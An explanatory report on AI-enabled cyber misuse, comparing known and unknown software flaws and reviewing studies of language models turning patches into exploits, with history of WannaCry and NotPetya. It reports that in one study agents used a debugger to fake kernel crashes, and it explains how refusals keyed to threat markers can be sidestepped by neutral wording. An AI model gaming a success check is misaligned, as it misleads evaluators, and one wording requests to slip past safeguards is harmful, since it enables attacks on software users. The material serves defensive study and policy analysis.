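# Novel vulnerability discovery versus known exploits in AI-enabled cyber misuse

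## Known flaws, unknown flaws and AI refusals

A vulnerability, or flaw, is an error in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do, such as read another user's files or take over a machine. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses a flaw to gain that access. For a long time, only a few specialists could find serious flaws and write exploits for them. Language models now do part of this work for both attackers and the people who repair software, and the companies that build the models try to keep them from helping with attacks. Which requests a model should refuse depends on where the worst harm would come from, and people who want to limit the misuse of AI disagree about that. Some worry most that AI could help many more people use malicious programs and flaws that are already public, while others worry most that it could find flaws no defender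 knows about and combine them into new attacks.

### The life of a flaw

Suppose a small company sells a program that hospitals and law firms use to exchange large files. In 2019, one of its programmers adds a feature for resuming interrupted uploads but forgets to make it check the length of one field. Nothing visibly goes wrong, and every copy the company ships from then on contains a flaw that nobody, including the company, knows about.

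On 12 January 2026 a security researcher reading the program notices the missing check, and on 15 January she reports it to the company, which confirms the error and starts fixing it. The flaw also needs a shared name, usually a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, a public dictionary of flaws that the MITRE corporation maintains with US government sponsorship. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, the finder typically asks MITRE or an authorised organisation for a number and describes the type of error, the maker and the affected code. The number can be marked "reserved" while details are missing. Many of the authorised organisations are software makers, and under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) the organisation whose remit fits best, often the maker of the product, gets the first chance to assign the number.

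The same rules assign numbers to flaws rather than to fixes, so a flaw should get one whether or not a fix exists. The rules let the parties decide when to publish. The parties often agree to an embargo, during which everyone keeps the flaw secret while the maker prepares the fix.

In the example, the company runs late. It publishes the CVE record on 10 February, with advice to switch off resumed uploads, but releases the patch only on 24 February. Once the record is public, both defenders and attackers can look up the flaw. The patch gives attackers more information, because anyone can compare the program before and after the fix to learn which flaw the maker repaired (patch comparison). Customers who install the update are safe from this flaw, but one hospital updates its servers only during a maintenance shutdown in June. Until then, it runs a program with a flaw whose location is public.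 *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, calls this interval the "patch gap".

Publishing a flaw can therefore increase attacks before it reduces them. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, cite an older study by Bilge and Dumitraş, who found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. Those attacks had gone on for 312 days on average. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by as much as five orders of magnitude. The sample is small, but the increase is what one would expect if secrecy had limited the exploits to a few attackers.

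Public records seldom give a full timeline for a real flaw, so they offer very little evidence of who knew about it first. An established framework names nine dates in a flaw's life, from its introduction to the day an organisation installs the fix. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy looked for these dates in the public records of 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation. They found a disclosure date for 98% of the flaws and evidence of when a patch appeared for 15.7%, but no record of when anyone told the maker. Most of the exploitation dates were the dates on which a catalogue listed the flaw, and 1,041 of them fell on days when a catalogue listed or imported a backlog, often years after the attacks began.

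### Zero-days and n-days

A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maker. RAND's *Zero Days Thousands Of Nights* explains that the name refers to the number of days the maker has known about the flaw. An n-day is a disclosed flaw, usually patched by the maker, that remains open on machines whose owners have not updated them.

Sources differ on what counts as a zero-day. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of a programme to secure important software with AI, defines zero-days as flaws unknown to the software's maker. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) from Google's threat intelligence team count a flaw as a zero-day if attackers exploited it before a patch was public, which gave them 90 for 2025. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) classes a flaw as a zero-day if it was first exploited on or before the date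 of its CVE record, and as an n-day if it was first exploited later. RAND mixes two ideas in one footnote, which explains the name by what the maker knows but defines the term by the absence of a public fix.

The tests can differ widely, as the invented flaw shows. The software's maker learned of the flaw on 15 January, published the CVE record on 10 February and released the patch on 24 February.

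| First attack | Anthropic: unknown to the maker | Charrier and colleagues: exploited before a public patch | *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*: exploited by the CVE date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January | zero-day | zero-day | zero-day |
| 1 February | not a zero-day | zero-day | zero-day |
| 17 February | not a zero-day | zero-day | n-day |
| 10 March | not a zero-day | not a zero-day | n-day |
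| Never | zero-day until 15 January | not counted | not counted |

The last row matters most for claims about AI. One of the flaws Anthropic reports had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years before the company told the maintainers, who patched it. It was a zero-day in Anthropic's sense, but it adds nothing to Google's count unless somebody exploited it before the patch. AI could therefore discover thousands of flaws without changing the yearly number of zero-day attacks.

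The term n-day is similarly ambiguous. Mandiant, Google's incident-response arm, uses it only for flaws first exploited after a patch is available, according to *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a post on Google's security forum. If a spy agency exploited a flaw the day before the patch came out, and criminals used it the following month against ten thousand users who had not updated, Mandiant would classify it as a zero-day. For those users, it was an n-day as Xiao and colleagues define the term, and a prompt update would have protected them.

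### Intrusions, refusals and classifiers

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Potter, Guo and colleagues, 2025) divides an intrusion into seven steps, of which exploiting a flaw is only one. Attackers study the target (reconnaissance), prepare malicious code and exploits (weaponization), get these to the target by email, web or USB stick (delivery), use the flaw (exploitation), install their software (installation), open a channel to control it (command and control), and then carry out their goal, such as data theft or sabotage (action on objectives).

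People can ask a language model for help with any of these steps. A refusal comes from the model itself, which learns in training to decline some requests. A classifier is a separate system that reads requests or answers and blocks or flags some of them. Because it sits outside the model, a company can loosen it for some customers only, as Anthropic did in October 2026 when it expanded a programme that offers reduced blocking to security professionals who qualify. A marker is a word or detail that ties a request to a familiar threat, such as the name of a piece of malware or the word "exploit". A model that relies on markers to decide what to refuse can let a harmful request through or decline a legitimate one, which is called a false refusal. False refusals are a serious problem in this field because so much of the work is dual-use, meaning useful for both defence and attack. For example,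 the researcher who found the missing length check did the same work an attacker would have had to do first.

### The two positions

One side argues that the catastrophic risk comes mainly from flaws that are already public. TechRadar's *Forget zero-days* reports that n-days, or publicly known flaws, made up more than 80% of the exploited flaws the security firm Flashpoint had tracked over four years. Xiao and colleagues also attribute a large fraction of real-world harm to n-days, and consider them in some ways more dangerous than unknown flaws because attackers can use the patch to find the error. They add that industrial control systems and medical devices are often slow or difficult to patch, so a published flaw can stay open for a long time in systems whose failure could do serious harm. On this view, AI could do great damage just by enabling many more people to use what experts have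 already found.

This position appeals to people who design refusals because a model can learn to decline requests that name public threats, perhaps with a tolerable rate of false refusals. The evidence above does not show that models should do this. Xiao and colleagues recommend faster patching and software built so that whole classes of error cannot occur. Flashpoint's percentage also needs care, because whether zero-days are the majority depends on which flaws are counted and how the term is defined. Mandiant, looking only at flaws disclosed in 2023, classed 97 of 138 exploited flaws as zero-days.

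The opposing side expects the catastrophe to come from flaws that defenders do not know about. Anthropic argues that serious flaws go unnoticed for years because few people have had the skill to find and exploit them, and that AI has sharply reduced the expertise, effort and cost required. By April 2026, its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. If attackers use such a flaw before defenders discover it, there is no patch to install, so a hospital that installs updates promptly is as exposed as one that does not.

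The worry extends beyond discovering flaws to exploiting them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that, in testing the same model, they were most concerned by its ability to turn flaws into building blocks for exploits and combine them into complete attack chains. An attack chain is a set of flaws or steps that together achieve what none achieves alone. Each piece may look minor, and a request to examine one piece of code can read like ordinary security research. People who hold this position therefore expect refusals triggered by familiar terms to miss the most dangerous use.

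Much of the evidence here is Anthropic's account of its own product, though outsiders can examine the flaws it describes in detail, which maintainers have since patched. The evidence also comes from defenders looking for flaws to repair, so it does not establish how easily attackers could do the same with the models and safeguards they would face.

The two camps overlap. All five people who wrote Anthropic's May 2026 post on attack chains also signed its June post on n-days. Someone who takes both dangers seriously still has to decide which one AI makes more likely to end in catastrophe, and which one refusals can help prevent.

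### Known flaws and marked requests

The dispute often confuses whether a flaw is already known with whether a request shows any sign of danger. The first depends on what people have discovered and published, and the second depends only on the wording that reaches the model. A request can show signs of danger or none at all, whether or not the flaw is known.

In March 2026, the flaw in the file-exchange program is public. An attacker could cite its CVE number and ask a model for a working exploit, which could trigger a refusal based on markers. The attacker could also supply two versions of the same code and ask what changed and why, as programmers do every day. This second request contains no marker, even though the flaw is just as well known.

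A year earlier, when nobody has noticed the missing check, an attacker could ask the model to review the upload feature for mistakes, in words that any conscientious developer might use. A tester at the company could ask it to find a zero-day in the program and write an exploit as proof. Both are looking for the same unknown flaw, and the tester's request is legitimate even though it sounds much more alarming than the attacker's.

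Even if nearly all attacks used known flaws, refusals based on markers might not stop them. That would depend on how many attackers had to reveal what they were doing to get help.

A flaw can be publicly known but unknown to the model. Xiao and colleagues tested Anthropic's models on 21 Windows flaws from January and February 2026, after every tested model's training cutoff. Defenders could look these flaws up, but a model without internet access could not recognise them. To follow a rule about being careful with known flaws, it would have to learn that they were known from a source other than its training. The name of an old piece of malware is also a clear warning sign in a request, but it does not show whether the flaw that will let the malware in is old or new, because the CVE Program's rules do not count general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability.

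This last point means that refusals can still hinder some attacks that use unknown flaws. Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju (2026), in *Zero Day Attacks*, examined 42 documented zero-day incidents and found that the flaws were new but the attackers' behaviour was not. They also examined two larger catalogues, with 380 and 892 records, but these are weaker evidence because they include only attacks on flaws not yet disclosed and so could hardly have shown anything else. If the pattern holds, an attacker with a new flaw must still carry out several familiar steps of the intrusion, and may well ask an AI model for help with one of them in familiar terms.

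## What past attacks relied on

WannaCry and NotPetya were, by the best available estimates, the two most expensive cyberattacks ever. Both were worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) that spread in May and June 2017 using flaws Microsoft had already patched. This supports the view that the catastrophic risk comes from known flaws. People who worry more about unknown flaws cite the same attacks, because the exploit behind them had been a government secret for years.

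### WannaCry and NotPetya

The US National Security Agency (NSA) developed the exploit, EternalBlue. Halstead and Righetti (2026) reconstruct its history from public accounts in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report from the research organisation GovAI. NSA analysts spent nearly a year finding flaws in an old Windows file-sharing protocol and writing the code to exploit them. The agency had the exploit by 2012 and used it for at least five years in espionage and counterterrorism. It worked over a network without a password or a click from the victim, and gave the attacker the highest level of control over the machine. About 400 million computers were vulnerable before Microsoft released a patch.

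Sometime before 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers stole the EternalBlue exploit and other tools from the NSA. The NSA warned Microsoft in early 2017, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published the exploit, so anyone could download working code for flaws that many computer owners had not yet fixed.

North Korean hackers launched WannaCry on 12 May, 28 days after the leak. Security researchers had found an early version in February that could not spread by itself, and EternalBlue added that ability. Each infected machine searched its own network and random internet addresses for other vulnerable machines, broke into them, encrypted their files and demanded a ransom. WannaCry reached about 230,000 machines in roughly seven hours. The hackers had programmed it to stop if a certain nonsensical web address existed, and its spread then slowed sharply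 when a researcher noticed the check and registered the address for a small fee. The hackers had also made mistakes in the payment system, and the ransom accounts received only about $250,000.

NotPetya followed on 27 June, 74 days after the leak. By Halstead and Righetti's own dates, only WannaCry came within two months of the leak, though they write that both attacks did. The Russian hackers behind NotPetya had started work in December 2016 and may have had the stolen tools by February, before the patch existed. They got their program into Ukrainian companies by tampering with M.E.Doc, an accounting package that 80% of the country's firms used. Inside each company's network, the program used EternalBlue and a second NSA exploit to infect machines without the patch. It also collected passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them to log in to others, whether or not those had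 the patch. It then made the data unrecoverable and displayed a ransom message that was probably a ruse. Unlike WannaCry, it did not jump from one organisation's network to another's, but the damage spread abroad because companies with offices in Ukraine, such as the shipping firm Maersk, had connected those offices to the rest of their networks.

### What the two attacks cost

Halstead and Righetti put the economic damage at about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya. The NotPetya figure rests mostly on a 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues, who counted $1.8 billion in losses at eight firms outside Ukraine and $7.3 billion in lost revenue at companies further down their supply chains. This could be too high, because some of the lost sales went to competitors or came back later, or too low, because it leaves out governments and all Ukrainian companies, even though Ukraine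 had about three quarters of the infections. A rougher estimate, based on the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that NotPetya cost the country 0.5% of its GDP, puts the worldwide total at only $2.6 billion. In the article that reported the minister's claim, the head of Ukraine's cyber police called such calculations rather arbitrary.

The WannaCry figure is weaker because Halstead and Righetti scaled it up from an estimate of £6 million for hospitals and specialist care in England, using assumptions they describe as highly subjective. They calculated a ceiling of $4 billion by multiplying the 230,000 infected machines by NotPetya's cost per machine, about $17,000.

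Both estimates are therefore only rough, order-of-magnitude figures. They are still well above the credible published estimates for other attacks. In a review by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the most expensive incidents were the thefts of data from the US government's personnel office ($760 million) and the health insurer Anthem ($376 million). Some worms of the early 2000s have much larger estimates, but those given for one of them, SoBig, at a single hearing of the US Congress in 2003 ranged from $500 million to $30 billion.

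### Why both sides cite them

People who worry about known flaws can point to the timing of WannaCry and NotPetya, which came 59 and 105 days after the March patch. Neither group of attackers had to discover anything, because they could download an exploit. If every owner had installed the patch, WannaCry could hardly have spread, and NotPetya could have spread only by using stolen passwords.

The opposing argument starts earlier, with the year of work at the NSA. In the data that Halstead and Righetti use, WannaCry and NotPetya are the only major worm attacks since 2009, and both came shortly after a leak of exploits of this quality. Nobody launched a comparable worm during the periods without such a leak, which suggests that attackers lacked the exploit. North Korea and Russia may have been unable to make one, or they may have had their own and been unwilling to waste them on an attack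 that would reveal them. Either way, exploits of this kind were scarce even for governments.

The patch also limited the damage, because many potential victims had installed it before the worms arrived. Halstead and Righetti estimate that worst-case versions of the two worms could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion in 2017. In these versions, WannaCry has no off switch, NotPetya spreads worldwide, and in some calculations no machine has the patch. The number of machines WannaCry had infected was doubling about every 1.2 hours before the researcher intervened, so a few more hours would have let it infect many more. Halstead and Righetti rightly call these extrapolations naive. One method gives $25 billion, another $408 billion, and a third trillions if the doubling continues until no vulnerable machine is left. In practice, defenders would have disconnected machines, and the worm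 would have run short of new targets. Security has also improved since 2017.

A third fact about the leak does not clearly support either side. After 14 April, anyone in the world could get the exploit, but the only large destructive worms came from two governments, even though individual hackers had regularly released worms from 1998 to 2005 that infected thousands to tens of millions of machines. One other worm, EternalRocks, used seven of the leaked NSA tools, but it carried nothing destructive, and its developer shut it down within weeks, after the press noticed it. Halstead and Righetti take this as a sign that turning an exploit into a working worm was still hard for most people, at least in the few months before most machines had the patch. A published exploit for a widespread flaw was therefore not enough for a catastrophe without someone who had the skill and will to build the rest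 of the worm quickly.

### Attacks before the patch, after it and without a flaw

Extortionists, as well as spies, use zero-days. In late September 2025, executives at many organisations received emails from people who said they had stolen data from the organisations' Oracle E-Business Suite, a program for running a company's finances and operations. The senders claimed to belong to CL0P, an established extortion brand. Charrier and colleagues at Google found that the attackers had been exploiting a zero-day in the program since at least 9 August, weeks before a patch was available, and saw suspicious activity dating back to 10 July. One criminal group linked to the CL0P name, or hackers associated with it, used zero-days in four of the five years from 2021 to 2025.

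In the same summer, at least two groups of attackers exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint Server as a zero-day, and three more exploited it after Microsoft released patches in late July, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. One criminal group used SharePoint flaws to install ransomware. A prompt update could have protected only the victims of the later groups, and counting the flaw in a single category hides this difference.

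In February 2026, BeyondTrust's remote access software had a flaw that let attackers run commands without logging in. Hacktron, an AI research agent working for defenders, had found the previously unknown flaw. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), citing Google's research, reports that one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its publication and five more within seven days. They stole data and installed cryptocurrency miners, among other things. The attacks that Google describes began only after the flaw was public.

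Many serious intrusions need no software flaw. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of what Mandiant saw in 2025, describes criminals who phone a company's IT help desk and talk the staff into letting them past the login checks. Others steal the digital tokens that keep a user logged in, or break into a software supplier and take the keys to its customers' accounts. Updating software faster would not stop any of this. These methods are known, but they do not involve n-days, and someone who says that "most attacks use known methods" may be counting the two together.

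### How many exploited flaws are zero-days

Google's yearly count of exploited zero-days has stayed fairly level since 2021, between 60 and 100. Charrier and colleagues counted 100 for 2023, 78 for 2024 and 90 for 2025. The count leaves out zero-days that attackers used without being detected. The undercount is probably largest for devices at the edge of a company's network, such as routers and security appliances, because most cannot run the software that detects intrusions.

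A newer analysis, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, covers the months in which AI models became much better at finding flaws. It concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. The number of flaws disclosed each month rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) gives the monthly averages for exploited flaws, and Help Net Security gives the totals. The n-day row was calculated by subtraction.

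| Google's figures | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws, total | 127 | 141 |
| Exploited flaws per month | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days per month | 8 | 11 |
| N-days per month (the difference) | about 2.5 | about 7 |
| Exploited flaws that Google rates high-risk, total | 28 | 75 |

Press accounts of these figures differ, partly because they compare different things. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports in its subheading that exploitation grew by almost 100%, but the monthly averages in the same article rose by about 71%. Comparing the two totals gives a rise of only 11%, because the second total covers eight months and the first covers twelve.

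Google's researchers attribute most of the growth to n-days. In *Google*, a news story for The Record, Greig (2026) quotes them describing quick exploitation of high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". They think attackers may be using AI to study patches and published exploits. The figures also show faster growth in n-days. Even allowing for rounding, the number of exploited n-days at least doubled, while the number of exploited zero-days rose by a little over a third.

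Zero-days are still the larger group, at roughly 70% of the exploited flaws in 2025 and roughly 60% in the first eight months of 2026. The 2025 share is about the same as Mandiant found among flaws disclosed in 2023. The monthly average rose by 7.5 flaws, and zero-days account for about 3 of them. That is a large part of the growth, although Infosecurity Magazine calls the increase in zero-days marginal.

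Much of the 2026 increase in zero-days depends on August, when Google counted 22, twice the average for the period. Without August, the year's average would have been between nine and ten a month, not far above 2025. The jump could be the first sign of attackers using AI to find flaws, or chance. Google's researchers warn that only about one in 431 disclosed flaws is exploited, so a single campaign or one software maker's release schedule can shift a month's figure.

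Steve Povolny of the security firm Exabeam told ITPro that he sees two possible explanations for the small rise in zero-days. AI models may be good at exploiting known flaws but not yet at discovering important new ones, or attackers may already be discovering many with AI and keeping them hidden because they are so valuable. He considers the second less likely because so many security researchers are also using AI to look for zero-days. Given Anthropic's results with Claude Mythos Preview, the first seems doubtful as a description of what AI can do, but more plausible as a description of what attackers have done so far. Hidden discoveries remain possible because the zero-day counts include only what somebody has detected.

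The same data understate the use of old flaws because the 141 flaws counted all became public in 2026. An attack in August 2026 through a flaw from 2017 adds nothing to the total. This may be one reason n-days are the large majority in Flashpoint's figures but the minority among the new flaws Google counts.

### Time-to-exploit and time to patch

Security firms also measure how quickly attackers use a flaw, but their published figures seem to contradict one another. Kutscher reports that the mean time-to-exploit fell to an estimated minus seven days in 2025; Google's figure for 2018 was 63 days. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) gives a median of 5 days and a mean of 28.5 days for what looks like the same interval.

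The two firms measure different intervals. Mandiant measures from the release of the patch to the first exploitation, so a flaw that attackers use before the patch gets a negative number. Rapid7 measures from the day the flaw becomes public to the day CISA adds it to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that the catalogue entry can come long after the attack that prompted it. In Rapid7's data, a zero-day that attackers had used for months before it became public could therefore appear as a flaw exploited within days of publication.

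A few zero-days exploited long before their patches can pull the average below zero, so a mean of minus seven days also does not show that attackers usually strike a week before the patch. Suppose they exploit one flaw 60 days before its patch, and two others 10 and 29 days after theirs. The mean is minus seven days, although two of the three were n-days and their users had time to update. The two figures from Rapid7 show the opposite effect, because a few slow cases pull the mean far above the median.

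The fall over time is more informative than the level, though some of the fall may come from better detection. Rapid7's median was 8.5 days the year before, and its mean was 61. The firm also counts 146 newly disclosed flaws of high or critical severity with confirmed exploitation in 2025, against 71 in 2024 and 7 in 2022. The 2022 figure is hard to accept as a measure of what attackers did, since Google counted at least 60 exploited zero-days that year. Some of the increase in Rapid7's count must come from the firm being able to confirm more cases.

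These figures don't show how long owners take to install a patch, which determines how much harm an n-day can do. Halstead and Righetti suppose that most machines would have taken several months to get the fix for the flaws behind EternalBlue. The attackers who used the BeyondTrust flaw needed four days. If those two speeds are typical, most machines are still unpatched when the first attacks on a published flaw begin. AI that shortens the attackers' part from days to hours would then add less harm than the long patching delay already allows.

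### Flaws, attacks and damage

Whether past attacks relied more on known or unknown flaws depends largely on what one counts. Counting flaws makes zero-days look important, because each flaw adds one to the total however many people it affected. An attack that uses several flaws can also be counted several times. Charrier and colleagues note that several attacks on mobile phones in 2025 chained three or more flaws, and that this raised the year's number of zero-days. A count of flaws also doesn't show whether the damage came before or after the patch. If the NSA's espionage qualifies as malicious exploitation, Google's definition would make the flaws behind EternalBlue and WannaCry zero-days, although almost all the known damage came after the patch.

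Familiar methods carry more weight when attacks are counted. Exploits were the most common way into a victim's network in Mandiant's 2025 cases, but accounted for only 32% of intrusions. Voice phishing, which deceives someone over the telephone, made up 11%, access left over from an earlier break-in 10%, and stolen credentials 9%, according to SecurityWeek. Ransomware attacks most often began with an earlier break-in, at 30% of cases, twice the previous year's share. Often one group gets in by a simple trick, such as a malicious advertisement, and passes the access to another group that does the damage. Kutscher concludes that the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 still came from basic human and organisational failures, and that AI was not the direct cause of that year's breaches.

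These percentages come from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which covers targeted attacks that the firm investigated for its clients, so they probably include few of the small, automated attacks that hit people with old software every day. The exploits they count can also involve either known or previously unknown flaws. According to SecurityWeek, the three flaws that attackers most often used to get in were in SAP NetWeaver, Oracle E-Business Suite and SharePoint. At least two of these, the Oracle and SharePoint flaws, started as zero-days, so unknown flaws had more than a minor role even when measured by number of intrusions.

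Known flaws also account for most of the estimated damage, because WannaCry and NotPetya, which both came after the patch, were far larger than any other attack with a credible estimate. But a total in dollars leaves out most of what zero-days have been used for. Among the zero-days exploited in 2025 that Charrier and colleagues could attribute, companies that sell surveillance tools and their customers used the most, ahead of government-run espionage groups. Groups linked to China used at least 10. Financially motivated criminals used nine, only two of which are reported to have led to ransomware. Reading a dissident's messages or stealing a defence ministry's plans can do grave harm that doesn't appear in any estimate of economic loss, and Halstead and Righetti deliberately exclude national security from theirs.

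Total damage is the most relevant of the three measures for catastrophic risk, but also the least stable, because it rests on two attacks in one summer. Halstead and Righetti consider $100 billion of damage plausible for a worst case in 2017. A worm that did that much damage by exploiting an unpatched flaw would cause about nine times as much as the two attacks combined.

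## How AI turns published fixes and known weaknesses into attacks

The WannaCry attackers could download a finished exploit because somebody had leaked it. Attackers who want to use a published flaw often have only the patch, a short notice from the software's maker, and any research published about it. Turning these into an exploit used to be slow, specialised work. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 Mandiant analysis in which 16 of 25 n-days took a month or more to exploit. AI models can now do much of this work in hours, and in November 2026 Google reported finding an attacker's system that did it without a person involved.

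### What a patch gives away

Before anyone notices the missing length check in the invented file-exchange program, an attacker has to search the whole program without knowing which part to examine, what kind of error to look for, or whether there is a serious error to find. A week without results could mean that the flaw is well hidden or that there isn't one.

The patch removes most of this uncertainty, because comparing the two versions shows which check was missing. The attacker still has to find an input that triggers the error, and then a way to use the error to take control of the machine. Both steps can be hard, but an input that triggers the error certainly exists.

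The two versions also provide a test. An input that crashes the old version but not the new one has very probably triggered the flaw that the patch repaired. An AI model can run this test itself as many times as needed, using each failure to improve the next attempt. Someone looking for an unknown flaw has no patched version to compare against, and may spend a long time on harmless crashes.

Some patches reveal more than others. Open-source developers publish the fix as readable code, often with a note explaining it. For Windows, Microsoft publishes only compiled files, which lack the names and structure that help a reader understand a program.

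### GPT-4 with and without a description

In an early experiment, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) measured how much a public description of a software flaw helps an AI agent exploit it (*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*). An agent is a program that lets a language model use tools and react to the results step by step. This one gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a web browser, a command line and web search, and attacked copies of real programs in a closed environment. The 15 flaws, which the paper calls "one-day" flaws, were in website software, a program that runs other software in isolation, and packages for the programming language Python. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) when given the public descriptions, but only one (7%) without them. Nine other models, including GPT-3.5, exploited none even with the descriptions.

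The 87% figure is the share of flaws exploited in at least one of five attempts. A single attempt worked only 40% of the time. The sample was also small and far from random, because it included only flaws that the researchers could reproduce in open-source software. Many were common website errors, and only eight were rated high or critical in severity.

The agent's access to web search is a more serious problem. In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Rohlf (2024) rejected the study's conclusions, calling the web access a critical piece of information and noting that the researchers had not released their prompts, the agent's code or the model's outputs. Fang and colleagues say OpenAI asked them not to publish the prompts. They stress that 11 of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training cutoff, so the model could not have memorised them, but the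 agent could still have found someone else's exploit online and adapted it.

Fang and colleagues conclude from the drop to 7% that finding a flaw is harder than exploiting it, but their own follow-up complicates this. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 still identified the right flaw in five programs, a third of the total, but exploited only one of those flaws. The descriptions must therefore have helped with the exploit as well as the search, perhaps by naming the page or field to attack. The agent was also very simple, at 91 lines of code. Without a description, it typically chose one type of attack and tried variations of it rather than going back to consider others. The 7% measures that agent in 2024 and is weak evidence of how well later models find flaws.

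The study also estimated that an average attempt cost $3.52, or $8.80 per successful exploit at a 40% success rate. Fang and colleagues compared this with $25 for a human expert, but they assumed the expert would need half an hour at $50 an hour.

### One hundred Linux flaws

A larger study avoids the problem of web access. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model, given a patch to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, could trigger the flaw that the patch had repaired. The cases came from a Google programme that pays researchers for demonstrating attacks on the kernel, so every flaw was already known to be exploitable. The study could use 100 of the 116 available cases.

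For each case, their system built the kernel as it was just before the fix and ran it in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can crash without harm. The agent could read the source code, run programs on the virtual machine and inspect its memory with a debugger, but could not use the internet. It had up to ten hours to produce a proof of concept, a small program that triggers the flaw but may not give its user any control. The researchers counted a kernel crash as success. They checked the stronger model's successful runs by hand and rejected four cases in which an agent had used the debugger to fake a crash.

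The stronger of the two configurations, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max at its highest reasoning setting, succeeded in 56 of the 100 cases. It succeeded in 52 in a second run, and in 63 in at least one of the two runs. A third run on the remaining cases added one more success, and further runs added none. A successful attempt took 12 minutes and cost about $2.50 on average. Including failures, the average was 19 minutes and $4.

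Memorised exploits do not seem to explain the results. The model succeeded in 34 of the 58 cases patched before its training cutoff (59%) and 22 of the 42 patched after it (52%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The agent could not have learned the answers to the later cases in training or looked them up.

In 29 of the stronger model's failed runs, the agent used the debugger to pause the kernel at chosen points in the code, and in all 29 the kernel reached at least one of those points. Pu and colleagues infer that reaching the relevant code is usually not the obstacle. This fits the idea that a patch shows where to look, but the agent must still create the exact conditions for the error. Race conditions, flaws that appear only when two operations overlap in time in a particular way, were much harder to trigger. The stronger model triggered 7 of 24 race conditions, compared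 with 49 of 76 other flaws.

Describing a security fix as something else gave only partial protection. Linux programmers attach a message to every change, and in 13 of the 100 cases the message did not mention that the old code had an error anyone could trigger. Some of these messages described the fix as a simplification. The model still triggered the error in 6 of the 13 cases. It succeeded in 44 of the 79 cases where the message mentioned the error but not how to trigger it, and in 6 of the 8 where the message gave the steps. The first and last groups are too small to show how much a vague message helps.

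The patch gap can be long for Linux because companies and volunteers maintain many versions of the kernel, for servers, phones and other devices, and have to add the fix to each one separately. Pu and colleagues write that this often takes dozens of days, and in some cases more than half a year.

### From a crash to a working exploit

A crash proves that someone has found the flaw, but an attacker usually wants control of the machine. Xiao and colleagues tested models on both steps, using 18 patches for the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript and the 21 Windows flaws mentioned earlier. For Firefox, the models received the changed source code. For Windows, they received the compiled files before and after the fix, an automatic reconstruction of the old code, a comparison of the two versions and Microsoft's public notice. Each model had three attempts at each step, with Anthropic's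 safeguards switched off.

| Model | Firefox: flaws triggered (of 18) | Firefox: working exploits | Windows: flaws triggered (of 21) | Windows: working exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |

The two models differ much less at triggering flaws than at exploiting them. Opus 4.8 built several of the pieces it needed for a Windows exploit but could not chain them together. Exploits also cost far more to produce than crashes. Mythos Preview's 18 Windows crashes cost roughly $2,200, or about $120 each, while the eight exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Findings about crashes, including those of Pu and colleagues, therefore do not necessarily apply to attacks.

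Success rates also depend heavily on which flaws researchers choose. In the benchmark *ExploitGym*, which also tested models with safeguards disabled, Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 flaws and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 120. Bollwerk's *ExploitBench* reports that *ExploitGym* contains 898 flaws, so the success rates were about 17% and 13%. Mythos Preview's success rate was about 40% on the patches that Xiao and colleagues used.

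Neither set of exploits would be a complete attack. The Firefox tests ran the JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser, and the Windows flaws only help someone who already has a limited account on the machine. Xiao and colleagues say that a lone operator with no specialised expertise could now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon. This claim goes somewhat beyond their experiment, in which the eight Firefox exploits took roughly 12 hours and experienced researchers had prepared the test environment. They acknowledge that real attackers would also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

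The timing is still worrying because Mozilla, which makes Firefox, puts fixes into its public source code before it releases the updated browser. For the patches in the study, the median gap was 19 days. Mythos Preview needed just under an hour for its first exploit, so an attacker watching the source code could have had one 18 days before users could install the fixed version. Until then, even the most careful user would have been as exposed as to a zero-day, although the flaw was already known and fixed in the source code. Mozilla has since begun releasing small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly.

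### Google's discovery of exploit_agent

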